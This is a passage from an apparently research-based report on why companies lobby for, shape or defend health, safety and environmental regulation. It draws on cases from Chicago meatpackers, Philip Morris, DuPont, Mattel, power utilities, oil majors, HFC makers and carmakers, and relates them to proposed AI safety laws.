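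AI developers have particular reason to oppose rules that could leave their computing equipment idle. If a regulator holds up a release for six months, the developer still pays for the chips it reserved to run the new model. The developers with the most computing power are therefore likely to accept audits and documentation but resist giving an agency the power to block releases. Amodei's request for such an agency doesn't fit this pattern. He may have expected Anthropic to get through the reviews faster than its competitors, or thought that the danger justified the cost.

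### Studies that find less support

*Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no significant link between a company's size and its support for bills. The researchers used GPT-4 to read lobbying reports from 2009 to 2022. Where the text was unclear, a second program inferred the position from the network of lobbyists, legislators and interest groups around the bill. The resulting dataset contains 279,104 positions.

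They then compared listed companies at the 90th percentile of employment with those at the 10th. The larger companies were 19.5 percentage points more likely to lobby. Among companies that lobbied, the larger ones devoted 4.5 percentage points more of their activity to monitoring bills without taking a side. The smaller ones devoted 1.8 points more to opposing bills and 1.3 points more to seeking amendments.

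The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues recorded whether a company supported a bill, regardless of whether the bill strengthened or weakened regulation. A company that supported a bill to weaken ozone standards would count as a supporter in their data and as an opponent of regulation in Macedoni and Weinberger's. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that large companies often watch a law without campaigning for it. They also found that monitoring increased after a bill became law. If AI developers behave like other large companies, many will follow how a safety law works in practice and say little about whether it should exist.

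When a bill was clearly about more or less regulation, businesses often favored less. Kim and colleagues cite the Safe Chemicals Act of 2011, which environmental groups supported and commercial industries opposed.

Companies were even more united on corporate governance, the rules on how managers answer to shareholders and regulators. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025), over 95% of comment letters from public companies took management's side, asking for less oversight of managers or more discretion for them. Only 23% of letters from institutional investors and 8% of letters from individuals did. The companies that wrote letters often had few institutional investors and a chief executive who also chaired the board.

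A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have little reason to support rules that restrict the managers who decide what it lobbies for and give it no obvious advantage over competitors. AI safety laws also restrict executives, who may dislike the restrictions even if a law hurts a competitor more.

Lobbying reports and comment letters show only part of what companies do to influence policy. *The Political Power of Firms*, a review of research on corporate influence, also covers charitable giving, political connections, undisclosed donations and the mobilization of employees. A company could support a rule in its lobbying report while funding a group that campaigns against it.

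### Small companies under drug and pollution rules

Macedoni and Weinberger also found more business closures in industries where regulation had increased, and small companies accounted for the whole difference. Heavily regulated industries tended to become more concentrated over time. They cautioned that these patterns don't prove that regulation caused the closures.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, had a better way to isolate the effect of regulation. He studied how US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules affected drug companies' research, using British trends as a comparison. Congress had tightened the rules in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that a new medicine worked. Research productivity could have fallen afterwards for another reason, such as chemists having already found the easier drugs, but that should have affected Britain too.

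The smaller American companies, ranked by research spending, suffered what he called "devastating" reductions in research productivity. The largest apparently benefited, because weaker competition increased their sales. Britain also introduced drug safety controls in the 1960s, so the comparison measures only the additional effect of the American rules.

Thomas's results are more relevant to proposals for licensing AI models than to SB 53. A drug company must pay for trials of each product before selling it, and the regulator may still refuse approval, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California.

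The results also don't show that the largest drug makers wanted the 1962 law, since a company can profit from a law it resisted. They don't show that the agency favored those companies either. An unbiased regulator may decide faster on applications from companies whose earlier work it knows, which gives older and larger companies an advantage. An AI regulator that had reviewed five of a developer's models might similarly need less time for the sixth.

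The economist Peter Pashigian found a comparable effect for pollution controls in "The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares" (1984). He compared manufacturing industries with high and low pollution-control costs, before and after the federal rules of the early 1970s. In the high-cost industries, the number of plants fell, the average plant became larger, and small plants lost market share. Production also came to rely more on capital and less on labor. But a large company can own many small plants, so fewer and larger plants don't necessarily mean fewer competitors.

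### Web vendors and apps after the GDPR

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, which made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. The regulation covers companies of all sizes, with only limited relief for small ones. Because enforcement started on a single day, researchers could compare markets just before and after it.

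Websites use outside vendors for advertising, hosting and measuring their audience. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) describe two ways the GDPR could favor larger vendors. Larger vendors have more resources for compliance, and websites that want fewer vendors may keep the large ones because their products are better. In the second case, large vendors would gain even if compliance cost every vendor the same.

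*Privacy and Market Concentration*, the journal version of the study, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors, which raised market concentration by 17%. MediaPost reported from an earlier version that the average number of advertising vendors per website fell by 24.3%, from 4.35 to 3.29, and the number of hosting vendors fell by 9.7%.

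In the 2022 version, Johnson and colleagues found that the overall effects on vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinized most. A new rule may therefore give large companies only a brief advantage unless regulators seem likely to enforce it.

Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained market share, but that doesn't show that either company had wanted the law. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration increased because of which vendors websites chose, not because of how visitors answered consent requests. Smaller vendors lost business because websites dropped them, which can happen even to a vendor that complies fully.

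The same could happen in AI. A hospital or bank that worries about its own liability might prefer a developer with an independent audit. A start-up below the revenue threshold would save the cost of the audit but might lose the customer. Small companies could then lose market share under a law that exempts them, and the leading developers would have a commercial reason to support the law after all.

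The GDPR seems to have had a much larger effect on mobile apps. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that the GDPR reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and because the law affected most of the store at once, its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes around the same time.

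Many apps have few users, so removing one often gives the market leaders little extra business. The leaders may gain more when an app is never launched, since it might have become a serious competitor. The state AI laws will probably discourage newcomers less than the GDPR did, because a developer above the revenue threshold can probably afford a compliance team.

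## Companies that asked to be regulated

Meatpackers, a cigarette maker, a chemical company and a toy maker all supported American health or safety rules before they became law. Their letters, testimony and lobbying are better evidence of their motives than market data, and enough time has passed to see what they got from the rules.

### The Chicago meatpackers

In the 1880s, three Chicago companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, sold pork and refrigerated beef across the United States and in Europe. Critics called them the Beef Trust. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882.

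*Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) traces how the meatpackers came to accept federal inspection. At first they hesitated, because asking for it would seem to admit that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they saw that a government stamp might reopen European markets. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' own expense, but Congress didn't adopt it, and by 1890 the packers wanted taxpayers to pay for inspection.

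Armour also lobbied over the details of the rules. A Senate bill of 1890 would have required meat to be salted for 60 days and inspected at the port of export. Armour's lobbyist got the inspections moved to Chicago and limited the rules on salted meat to exports bound for countries that demanded them. Germany rejected the resulting law because it didn't cover carcasses, so Congress passed a broader one in March 1891. It required inspection of live animals and carcasses for export, and offered inspection for meat sold across state lines. Exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

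The 1891 law helped the big packers at home too, because the government spent most of its inspection budget on larger companies, and inspected meat sold for slightly more. But inspectors condemned diseased animals, and the packers bore the loss, which small competitors without inspectors avoided. Some of the big packers' condemned meat secretly reached the domestic market until Congress introduced penalties in 1895.

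In February 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about filthy packing plants, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge then proposed compulsory inspection, paid for by the packers, of meat sold across state lines or abroad. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers at the House hearings, had "no objection" to any number of inspectors as long as the packers didn't have to pay for them. He also complained that smaller companies had a "tremendous advantage" because inspectors condemned none of their meat, and he asked Congress to bring them under the same rules. The final law did so, and taxpayers kept paying for the inspectors.

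Wilson's request is the best evidence that the packers wanted to raise their rivals' costs, but it was also reasonable, since his companies already bore a cost that their competitors escaped. The law did more than equalize that cost. A plant that the Department of Agriculture judged too small to justify an inspector had to stop selling across state lines. Small plants that did get an inspector often had to rebuild or buy separate machinery, while the modern Chicago plants needed few changes.

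Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Some of the missing 623 may have kept selling within their own states, which the federal law didn't cover. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth to more than 9% over the same period, but *The Jungle* was published in 1906, so starting from that year makes the increase look larger. The big packers' share of federally inspected slaughter reached 69% in 1919. By 1929, after refrigerated trucks had made it easier to slaughter animals near the ranches, their share had fallen to 58%, slightly less than in 1908.

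Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, calls both laws cronyism, but he rejects historian Gabriel Kolko's older claim that the packers had lobbied for a government-run cartel. He says they mostly tried to soften other people's proposals. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, found that the pressure for the 1891 law came partly from local slaughterhouses that were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef. These small companies may have been the first to try to raise a rival's costs.

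Historians disagree about how much the public gained. Libecap, quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, saw no evidence of a major health problem from beef at the time of the 1891 law. Newman argues that cooking made most diseased meat safe, and cites an industry estimate that the 1906 law added three to five cents a pound to prices. But he accepts that condemning diseased animals improved the meat supply, and he names several scholars who think the laws served the public. The secret sales of condemned meat support that view, since the packers' concern for their brands apparently didn't always protect customers.

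### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, went to court in the 1990s to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. It won in the Supreme Court in March 2000, but by then it had told the press that it was open to some regulation. It spent much of the next decade lobbying for a law that would let the FDA regulate cigarettes.

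McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, studied the company's reasons using about 3,000 relevant internal documents released after the industry's legal settlement with the states. The company said publicly that it wanted predictable rules. It had tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. In private, executives talked mostly about becoming a normal, legitimate corporation again. In a 2001 company poll, 50% of adults had an unfavorable view of Philip Morris, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation.

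Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable, and they expected a Republican Congress to write a milder law than a later Democratic one. A better image could also help in court. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed.

Competitors play a small part in this account. McDaniel and Malone found that Philip Morris welcomed its competitors' opposition because it made the company look reasonable. One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that the opposition would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco". A commercial motive against rivals is still possible, since companies may avoid writing down such motives, particularly after years of lawsuits. But image and legal risk are the better-documented explanation.

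The company wanted the law to keep the federal rule that blocked certain state lawsuits, and its chief lobbyist threatened to kill any bill that repealed that rule. It opposed graphic warnings and any standard that would remove nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It also wanted to keep using the word "light", which the National Cancer Institute had found misleading.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act passed in June 2009. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) went through it clause by clause in *Compromise or Capitulation?*. The FDA could order companies to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it, and it couldn't ban cigarettes. The law banned flavors such as strawberry and chocolate but left out menthol. Philip Morris lost on other points. The law required large graphic warnings, ended the use of "light" to describe cigarettes, and restored states' power to regulate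 cigarette marketing.

The clause that mattered most for competition exempted products already on sale by 15 February 2007, such as Philip Morris's Marlboro, from FDA approval, while new products generally needed it. Joel Nitzkin, a public-health doctor whom Landman (2009) quoted, complained that this protected existing cigarettes from newer and possibly less harmful products. Limits on advertising also favored Marlboro because it was already well known. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the American market at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. Its competitor R.J. Reynolds called the bill the most anti-competitive in decades, as Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* reported.

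A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris. Glantz and colleagues thought that even a perfect public-health law would have helped the company, because any law that slows change in a market helps its leader.

The law doesn't seem to have raised Philip Morris's market share, though it may have slowed the decline. Annual reports from Altria, its parent company, put the share at around 50% for most of the following decade and about 46% in 2024. The law also didn't drive out cheap competitors. Altria (2026) reported that discount cigarettes made up 33.8% of retail sales in the second quarter of 2026, up 2.6 percentage points in a year, and that makers outside the three largest accounted for nearly half of those discount sales. The FDA funds its tobacco work with fees that rise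 with each company's sales, so they don't burden a small maker more heavily than Philip Morris.

### What the same law did to vaping

The 2007 cut-off date had a much greater effect on electronic cigarettes, which hardly existed in the United States at the time. In 2016 the FDA extended the law to them, so nearly every vaping product needed approval. The law professor Jonathan Adler noted on The Volokh Conspiracy that Altria and Reynolds had supported the move. Adler, Morriss and colleagues (2016) argued in *Baptists, Bootleggers, and E-Cigarettes* that such rules protected cigarettes from a less dangerous competitor and might harm public health.

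Adler and his co-authors disclosed in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigs* that the vaping company NJOY had paid them for a market study, though they said it had no control over their conclusions. A response in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *E-Cigarette Regulation*, accused them of letting their theory go beyond the facts. The date supports the critics. It is the day the House version of the tobacco bill was introduced in 2007, so Philip Morris is very unlikely to have chosen it with vaping in mind.

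Still, the approval process did favor large companies. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized vaping products from only four companies: Reynolds, Juul, NJOY (which Altria had bought in 2023), and a subsidiary of Japan Tobacco. But thousands of unauthorized disposable vapes, mostly from China, reached American shops, and Altria estimated that they made up more than half of the market. The rule kept out only the newcomers who obeyed it, so a company that backs a strict approval rule to hold off competitors also depends on the government to enforce it.

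The 2009 law's benefit to the public is hard to measure. About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 11% in 2023, but smoking had been declining for decades, and Congress also raised the federal cigarette tax sharply in 2009. Industry lawsuits kept the graphic warnings off packs for more than a decade. Before the law passed, *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) warned that it would burden an agency with little expertise in tobacco. The FDA's commissioner at the time shared that concern and also feared that smokers would take regulation as a sign that cigarettes were safe.

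### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable research showed a danger to health. After the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, DuPont and other companies formed an alliance to resist further limits.

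DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production by half before the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, the company said it would stop making CFCs.

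In "There's Money in the Air" (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe looked for a business reason for DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. CFCs were cheap and many companies made them, so profits were low. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The likely replacements would cost several times as much, and few customers would pay for them while CFCs were still available. A limit on CFCs would create a market for the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe argued that DuPont expected to win a large part of that market because it was good at developing chemicals and had already done some of the research.

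This explains why DuPont wanted an international agreement rather than an American law, which would have left its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs. It explains the timing less well. DuPont had largely stopped its research on replacements around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely, and in 1986 it said it still needed about five years to bring them to market. The British company ICI was working on the same leading replacement. DuPont had a good chance of beating its competitors but could have lost to them, and competing required it to spend heavily and close profitable plants.

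DuPont also faced other pressures. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force a decision on CFCs. If DuPont had kept resisting, it might have faced a stricter American law and lawsuits over skin cancer. The prospect of selling replacements probably made it easier to give in, and may have determined how far the company went, but DuPont was considering the question because of the science and the threat of regulation.

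Customers paid for the change through more expensive refrigerants and redesigned equipment, but the public gained a great deal. A United Nations-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, however, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well. DuPont had no commercial reason to look for a solution that didn't involve selling another gas.

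### Mattel and toy testing

In 2007, Mattel recalled large numbers of Chinese-made toys, some because of lead paint and many more because of small magnets that children could swallow. It later paid a $2.3 million penalty over as many as two million toys with too much lead in the paint. After recalls by Mattel and other companies, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008 with almost no votes against it.

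The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 set strict limits on lead in children's products and required makers to have them tested by an approved outside laboratory. Mattel, which ran its own laboratories, wanted the law to accept their tests. The final version allowed this if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that a company's laboratory protected consumers at least as well as an independent one and that its staff could report pressure from management in confidence. The commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories in 2009.

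Any toy maker could apply for this arrangement, but only a large one could use it, because a laboratory is a fixed cost. Testing a design is also a fixed cost. A $2,000 test adds $10 to each toy in a batch of 200 and a tenth of a cent to each toy in a run of two million. Small workshops that made wooden toys by hand, and had nothing to do with the recalls, said the law would put them out of business and formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to fight for changes. The commission postponed much of the testing requirement, and in 2011 Congress exempted companies with less than about $1 million in yearly sales from some of the outside tests on products they made in small numbers.

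Mattel's most urgent problem was that parents had stopped trusting its toys, and a federal testing law could help restore that trust. It also had little hope of stopping the bill. It had little reason to want to hurt the workshops, which took very little business from it, and its larger competitors, such as Hasbro, could afford the tests. The clause on in-house laboratories saved Mattel money whether or not any competitor suffered.

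Children probably benefited from the law. The commission counted 19 toy recalls over lead in the 2008 fiscal year and 4 in 2011. The drop wasn't all due to the law, because recalls depend partly on how hard inspectors look, and manufacturers had already begun to check their suppliers more carefully after 2007. Congress could have avoided much of the burden on small makers by writing the later exemptions into the original law, without giving up the limits on lead.

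### How the companies used their influence

None of these companies started the campaign for its law. Foreign governments, novelists, scientists and parents had made some rule likely before the companies supported one. According to Barker, American railroads came to support the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 in the same way. Their executives resisted federal regulation until they thought it was inevitable, then worked to shape it. A company that expects a rule either way compares the bill it can get with the one it fears, and may support a law that leaves it worse off than before.

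The companies had much more influence over particular clauses. The meatpackers got taxpayers to pay the inspectors, and Mattel could use its own laboratories. Some clauses helped companies that had not sought them, as the 2007 cut-off date helped cigarette makers when vaping arrived. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, gives the example of a thirteenth-century English cloth standard that happened to match the looms of London weavers. To avoid such favors, Yandle prefers laws that set a result and let each company choose how to achieve it.

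DuPont stood to make a lot of money from replacing CFCs, and the agreement it supported was probably the most beneficial of these rules. The small packers and toy makers suffered mainly because of how lawmakers distributed the costs, and a different clause could have spared many of them without weakening the protection.

The clauses to watch in AI laws decide who pays for an evaluation, who may carry it out, and which models are exempt. A law that let a developer's own testing team replace an independent evaluator would resemble Mattel's arrangement and would most benefit companies that already have such a team. An exemption for models released before a certain date would resemble the tobacco clause, but it would lose its value faster because developers replace their models far more often than Philip Morris replaces its cigarette brands.

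## Whether companies defended rules they had already paid for

The meatpackers and Philip Morris lobbied hardest while Congress was still writing the laws. Defending a law years later, against a government that wants to repeal it, takes a different kind of commitment. Power companies, oil producers, chemical makers, carmakers and drug companies have had to decide whether to defend a rule after spending money to comply with it.

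### How a law can create its own defenders

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed research on how policies change later politics. In one of his examples, veterans organized after Congress had begun to make Civil War pensions more generous, and then demanded more. People also adapt to a policy by learning skills, buying equipment or choosing where to live, which makes the policy harder to reverse. Pierson took a list of conditions for this "lock-in" from the economics of technology: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and a general expectation that the arrangement will last.

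Compliance systems meet some of the conditions for lock-in, since they are expensive to set up and staff get better at running them. But lock-in is strongest when reversing a policy creates a new cost. American workers pay for the pensions of current retirees, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for those retirees and once for itself. Repealing a safety rule doesn't usually make companies pay twice.

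A law can also help its opponents organize. Pierson cites the regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which covered many industries at once. These laws made executives more aware of their common interests and strengthened business lobbies such as the US Chamber of Commerce.

Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), asked why some American reforms lasted and others unraveled. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed dozens of loopholes, but Congress soon began to open new ones. Patashnik argued that reforms last when they break up the old alliances and give new groups a stake in the new system. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and Julian Zelizer explained that a law that spreads its benefits thinly over the public rarely produces organized defenders unless it also pays service providers who want to keep the business.

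Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described the opposite process in "When Policies Undo Themselves" (2015). A policy can undermine its own support when it imposes unexpected losses on organized groups, when politicians can win over voters who fear losing something, or when new alternatives become available. Galvin and Thurston likewise warned in "The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback" that a new policy doesn't automatically turn the people it affects into supporters.

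Researchers know more about what policy feedback can do than about how often it happens. As Patashnik and Zelizer noted, many studies start from cases in which feedback occurred. Pierson pointed out that when lock-in is very strong, nobody tries to reverse the policy, so there is no fight to study. Famous fights over repeal are therefore a skewed sample. They can help explain why companies take a side, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies defend a rule.

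### Power companies and mercury

In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the first federal limits on mercury and other toxic metals from coal- and oil-fired power plants. The industry fought the limits in an "epic legal battle" (E&E News, *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*). In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered the cost before deciding to regulate. By then the main deadline had passed, and many companies had already bought the equipment they needed to comply.

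The power industry had opposed the rule, but defended it when the Trump administration moved to revisit it. In July 2018, Clean Energy Group (2018), a coalition of power companies, and six other organizations asked the EPA to leave the rule in place. The six included the associations of investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities and two unions. They estimated that plant owners had spent more than $18 billion to comply. According to Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018), American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others wanted the rule kept because they couldn't recoup what they had spent.

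Repeal wouldn't have refunded what the companies had spent, but it could have made it harder for them to recover the money from customers, so their argument wasn't the sunk-cost fallacy. In a second letter, Clean Energy Group (2019) and its allies warned that repeal could endanger "the recovery of these sunk costs". State commissions set the prices that many American utilities charge, and a utility that installs a filter asks its commission for permission to bill customers for it over many years. Many of these requests were still under review. If the federal rule disappeared, a consumer group could argue that customers shouldn't pay for equipment the law no longer required.

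The utilities could therefore still recover much of their spending, and the rule helped them do it. No commission guarantees AI developers a return on their safety teams, so the best-documented motive in the mercury case doesn't apply to them.

Some power companies may also have wanted to burden competitors. Owners of nuclear and gas plants benefit when coal power becomes more expensive, and a coal plant that switched off its controls would have been cheaper to run than one that kept them on. The utilities mentioned neither point in their letters, but they asked for less frequent performance tests at plants that run less often, so they were still looking for savings.

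The strongest opposition came from suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Murray Energy, Power Industry Divided Over Keeping EPA Mercury Rule* (2018) reported that Murray Energy, the country's largest underground coal mining company, wanted the rule rescinded completely. Its customers had already paid for the controls, but Murray would keep losing sales as long as the rule discouraged them from burning coal.

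In 2020 the EPA withdrew its finding that regulating the plants was "appropriate and necessary" but left the limits in place, giving each side part of what it wanted. Shortly before the decision, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that coal executives had lobbied for the change and that utilities, unions and business groups opposed it. After the decision, another coal company, Westmoreland, sued to strike down the limits themselves. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023.

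The utilities' letters may have helped save the limits, but the EPA might have kept them anyway for legal reasons. It said that an earlier court decision prevented it from simply removing power plants from the list of industries it had to regulate.

In 2024 the EPA tightened the rule. It cut the particle limit for existing coal plants by two-thirds, required continuous monitoring, and lowered the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal (National Law Review, *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, 2026). The association of cooperative utilities, which had signed both letters defending the 2012 rule, sued to overturn the new one.

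The Trump administration exempted 71 coal plants from the tighter mercury and air toxics limits in 2025 and repealed those limits in February 2026. Earthjustice, an environmental group that sued over the exemptions, said in its press release *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants* that most of the plants covered already met the tighter limits or were on track to do so. Even if that is right, being able to meet the limits easily gave the plants' owners little reason to fight for them.

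The EPA repealed the tighter limits before their main compliance date in 2027 but kept the 2012 limits, which its deputy administrator called "highly effective" in a quote in AP's *Trump administration eases limits on coal plants for emitting mercury, other toxins* (2026). The 2012 limits have now remained in force under two administrations that wanted to help the coal industry.

### Oil companies and methane

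Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. In 2016 the EPA limited methane emissions from new and modified oil and gas facilities, and in 2019 it proposed to drop those limits. ExxonMobil had already written to the agency in support of regulation, and executives from Shell and BP had publicly called for it. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers, supported the repeal.

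The EPA estimated that its proposed repeal would save the whole industry $17 million to $19 million a year. ExxonMobil alone earned about $14 billion in 2019, so compliance cost it very little by comparison. The large companies had also promised to reduce their methane emissions voluntarily, so they would still have had some of the expense after a repeal.

They had more at stake in the reputation of natural gas, which they sold as a cleaner fuel than coal. That argument fails if too much gas leaks before anyone burns it. In 2020 the French energy company Engie dropped talks on a gas contract worth about $7 billion with the American exporter NextDecade after the French government raised concerns about methane. Engie bought gas from the same project two years later, so the damage to trust was temporary.

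The large companies may also have wanted to raise their rivals' costs. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to address methane from existing wells once it limits methane from new ones. Smaller producers own many old wells that yield little oil or gas, and a leak inspection can cost a large share of what such a well earns. ExxonMobil, Shell and BP all supported rules for existing wells. Their support fits both this motive and concern for the reputation of gas, and it isn't possible to tell the two apart from the companies' public statements.

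The companies did little to defend the rules beyond giving speeches and writing letters. States and environmental groups brought the lawsuits. All three companies belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that supported the repeal. The French company Total left the institute in January 2021, partly over methane.

The EPA repealed the limits in August 2020. Democrats won control of Congress and the presidency that winter, and in June 2021 Congress restored the limits with a few Republican votes. BP and Shell supported that vote, and even the American Petroleum Institute had by then accepted federal methane regulation. The companies' support may have made the vote easier, but the limits would not have returned without the change in political control.

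The EPA adopted stricter limits for new and existing wells at the end of 2023. In 2025 it postponed several of the deadlines to January 2027, and Congress delayed a separate fee on methane emissions until 2034. The oil industry had opposed the fee from the start.

### Honeywell, Chemours and HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products but strongly warm the climate. In 2015 the EPA banned certain HFCs in products such as supermarket refrigerators and car air conditioners. Two foreign chemical companies, Mexichem and Arkema, sued. Honeywell joined the case on the EPA's side, as did Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business that year.

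Honeywell and Chemours had both developed replacements for HFCs that warm the climate far less. Honeywell had put about $900 million into research and production, and Chemours was building a $300 million plant in Texas. Chinese manufacturers made large quantities of cheap HFCs, so the new chemicals, like DuPont's replacements for CFCs, needed a ban to sell well. Unlike a utility's spending on filters, these investments could produce a profit if the rule survived.

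In August 2017 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the EPA couldn't force companies that had already switched to HFCs to switch again. The Trump administration didn't try to revive the rule. But Honeywell, Chemours and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and then appealed to the Supreme Court, which turned them down in October 2018. The two companies went much further to defend the rule than the oil producers did.

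They then asked Congress for a new law. The main trade association for makers of air conditioners and refrigerators joined them, because states had begun to write their own HFC rules and its members didn't want a different standard in each state. Environmental groups and the US Chamber of Commerce also supported the bill. President Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending package. The act requires an 85% cut in the production and import of HFCs by 2036.

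The AIM Act is stronger than the rule it replaced. It also favors established producers, because the EPA gives most of the permits to make or import HFCs to companies that did so in the past and reserves only a small share for newcomers. The import limits also hold back foreign competitors. The climate still benefits, but customers have had to pay for new equipment, and in 2025 they struggled to find one of the new refrigerants.

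In September 2025 the EPA proposed to relax and postpone some restrictions on HFCs in new equipment. Congress set the overall cut in HFCs by statute, so the agency can't abolish it on its own.

### Carmakers and California's standards

California can set its own limits on car emissions if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may adopt those limits. In early 2017 carmakers asked the new Trump administration to reconsider the federal standards, which required emissions to fall by about 5% a year. The administration went further than many carmakers had wanted and proposed freezing the standards after 2020 and taking away California's authority.

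The companies then split. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW, which together sold about 30% of new cars in the United States, agreed with California to cut emissions by 3.7% a year. The agreement was easier to meet than the original standards. It also protected the four companies from building different cars for different states, and from a much stricter rule if the Democrats won the next election. Their plans for electric cars also worked better under rising standards.

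General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the administration's side in court. The administration's Justice Department also opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies that had signed the agreement, but closed it without action a few months later.

The EPA revoked California's waiver in September 2019, and in 2020 the government set a weaker national standard that tightened by 1.5% a year. The agreement preserved part of California's policy because the companies had promised to follow it voluntarily. Within weeks of Joe Biden's election, General Motors withdrew from the lawsuit. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, by then part of Stellantis, followed in February 2021, and the EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

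California then adopted a much more demanding rule, which required 35% of new cars in the 2026 model year to be plug-in hybrids or produce no exhaust emissions, rising to 100% in 2035. In 2024, electric cars made up about 8% of new sales nationwide. The share was much higher in California but well below the target in most of the states that had copied its rule.

This time the industry didn't split the same way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, campaigned for repeal, and General Motors asked its office staff to contact their senators. Congress overturned the waiver, and President Trump signed the repeal in June 2025. California and ten other states sued to save the rule.

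General Motors had planned to spend $35 billion on electric and self-driving vehicles between 2020 and 2025. Ford had also spent heavily, but its electric-car division lost about $5 billion in 2024, and in December 2025 the company announced $19.5 billion in write-downs and other charges, mostly from electric cars. Ford had defied Trump in 2019 to support California, but in December 2025 its chief executive joined him at the White House to welcome weaker federal fuel-economy standards.

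Tesla had a different interest because it earned $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling surplus emission credits to other carmakers. In 2025 it asked the EPA to keep the federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars. The agency abolished them in February 2026, when it revoked the scientific finding they were based on.

### Drug companies and the FDA's authority

In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the FDA's approval of mifepristone, an abortion pill that had been on the market since 2000. Within days, hundreds of drug-industry executives signed an open letter calling for the decision to be reversed. The signers included Albert Bourla of Pfizer and the heads of many small biotechnology companies. Companies and investors also filed briefs in the appeals, and the industry's main trade association filed one in the Supreme Court.

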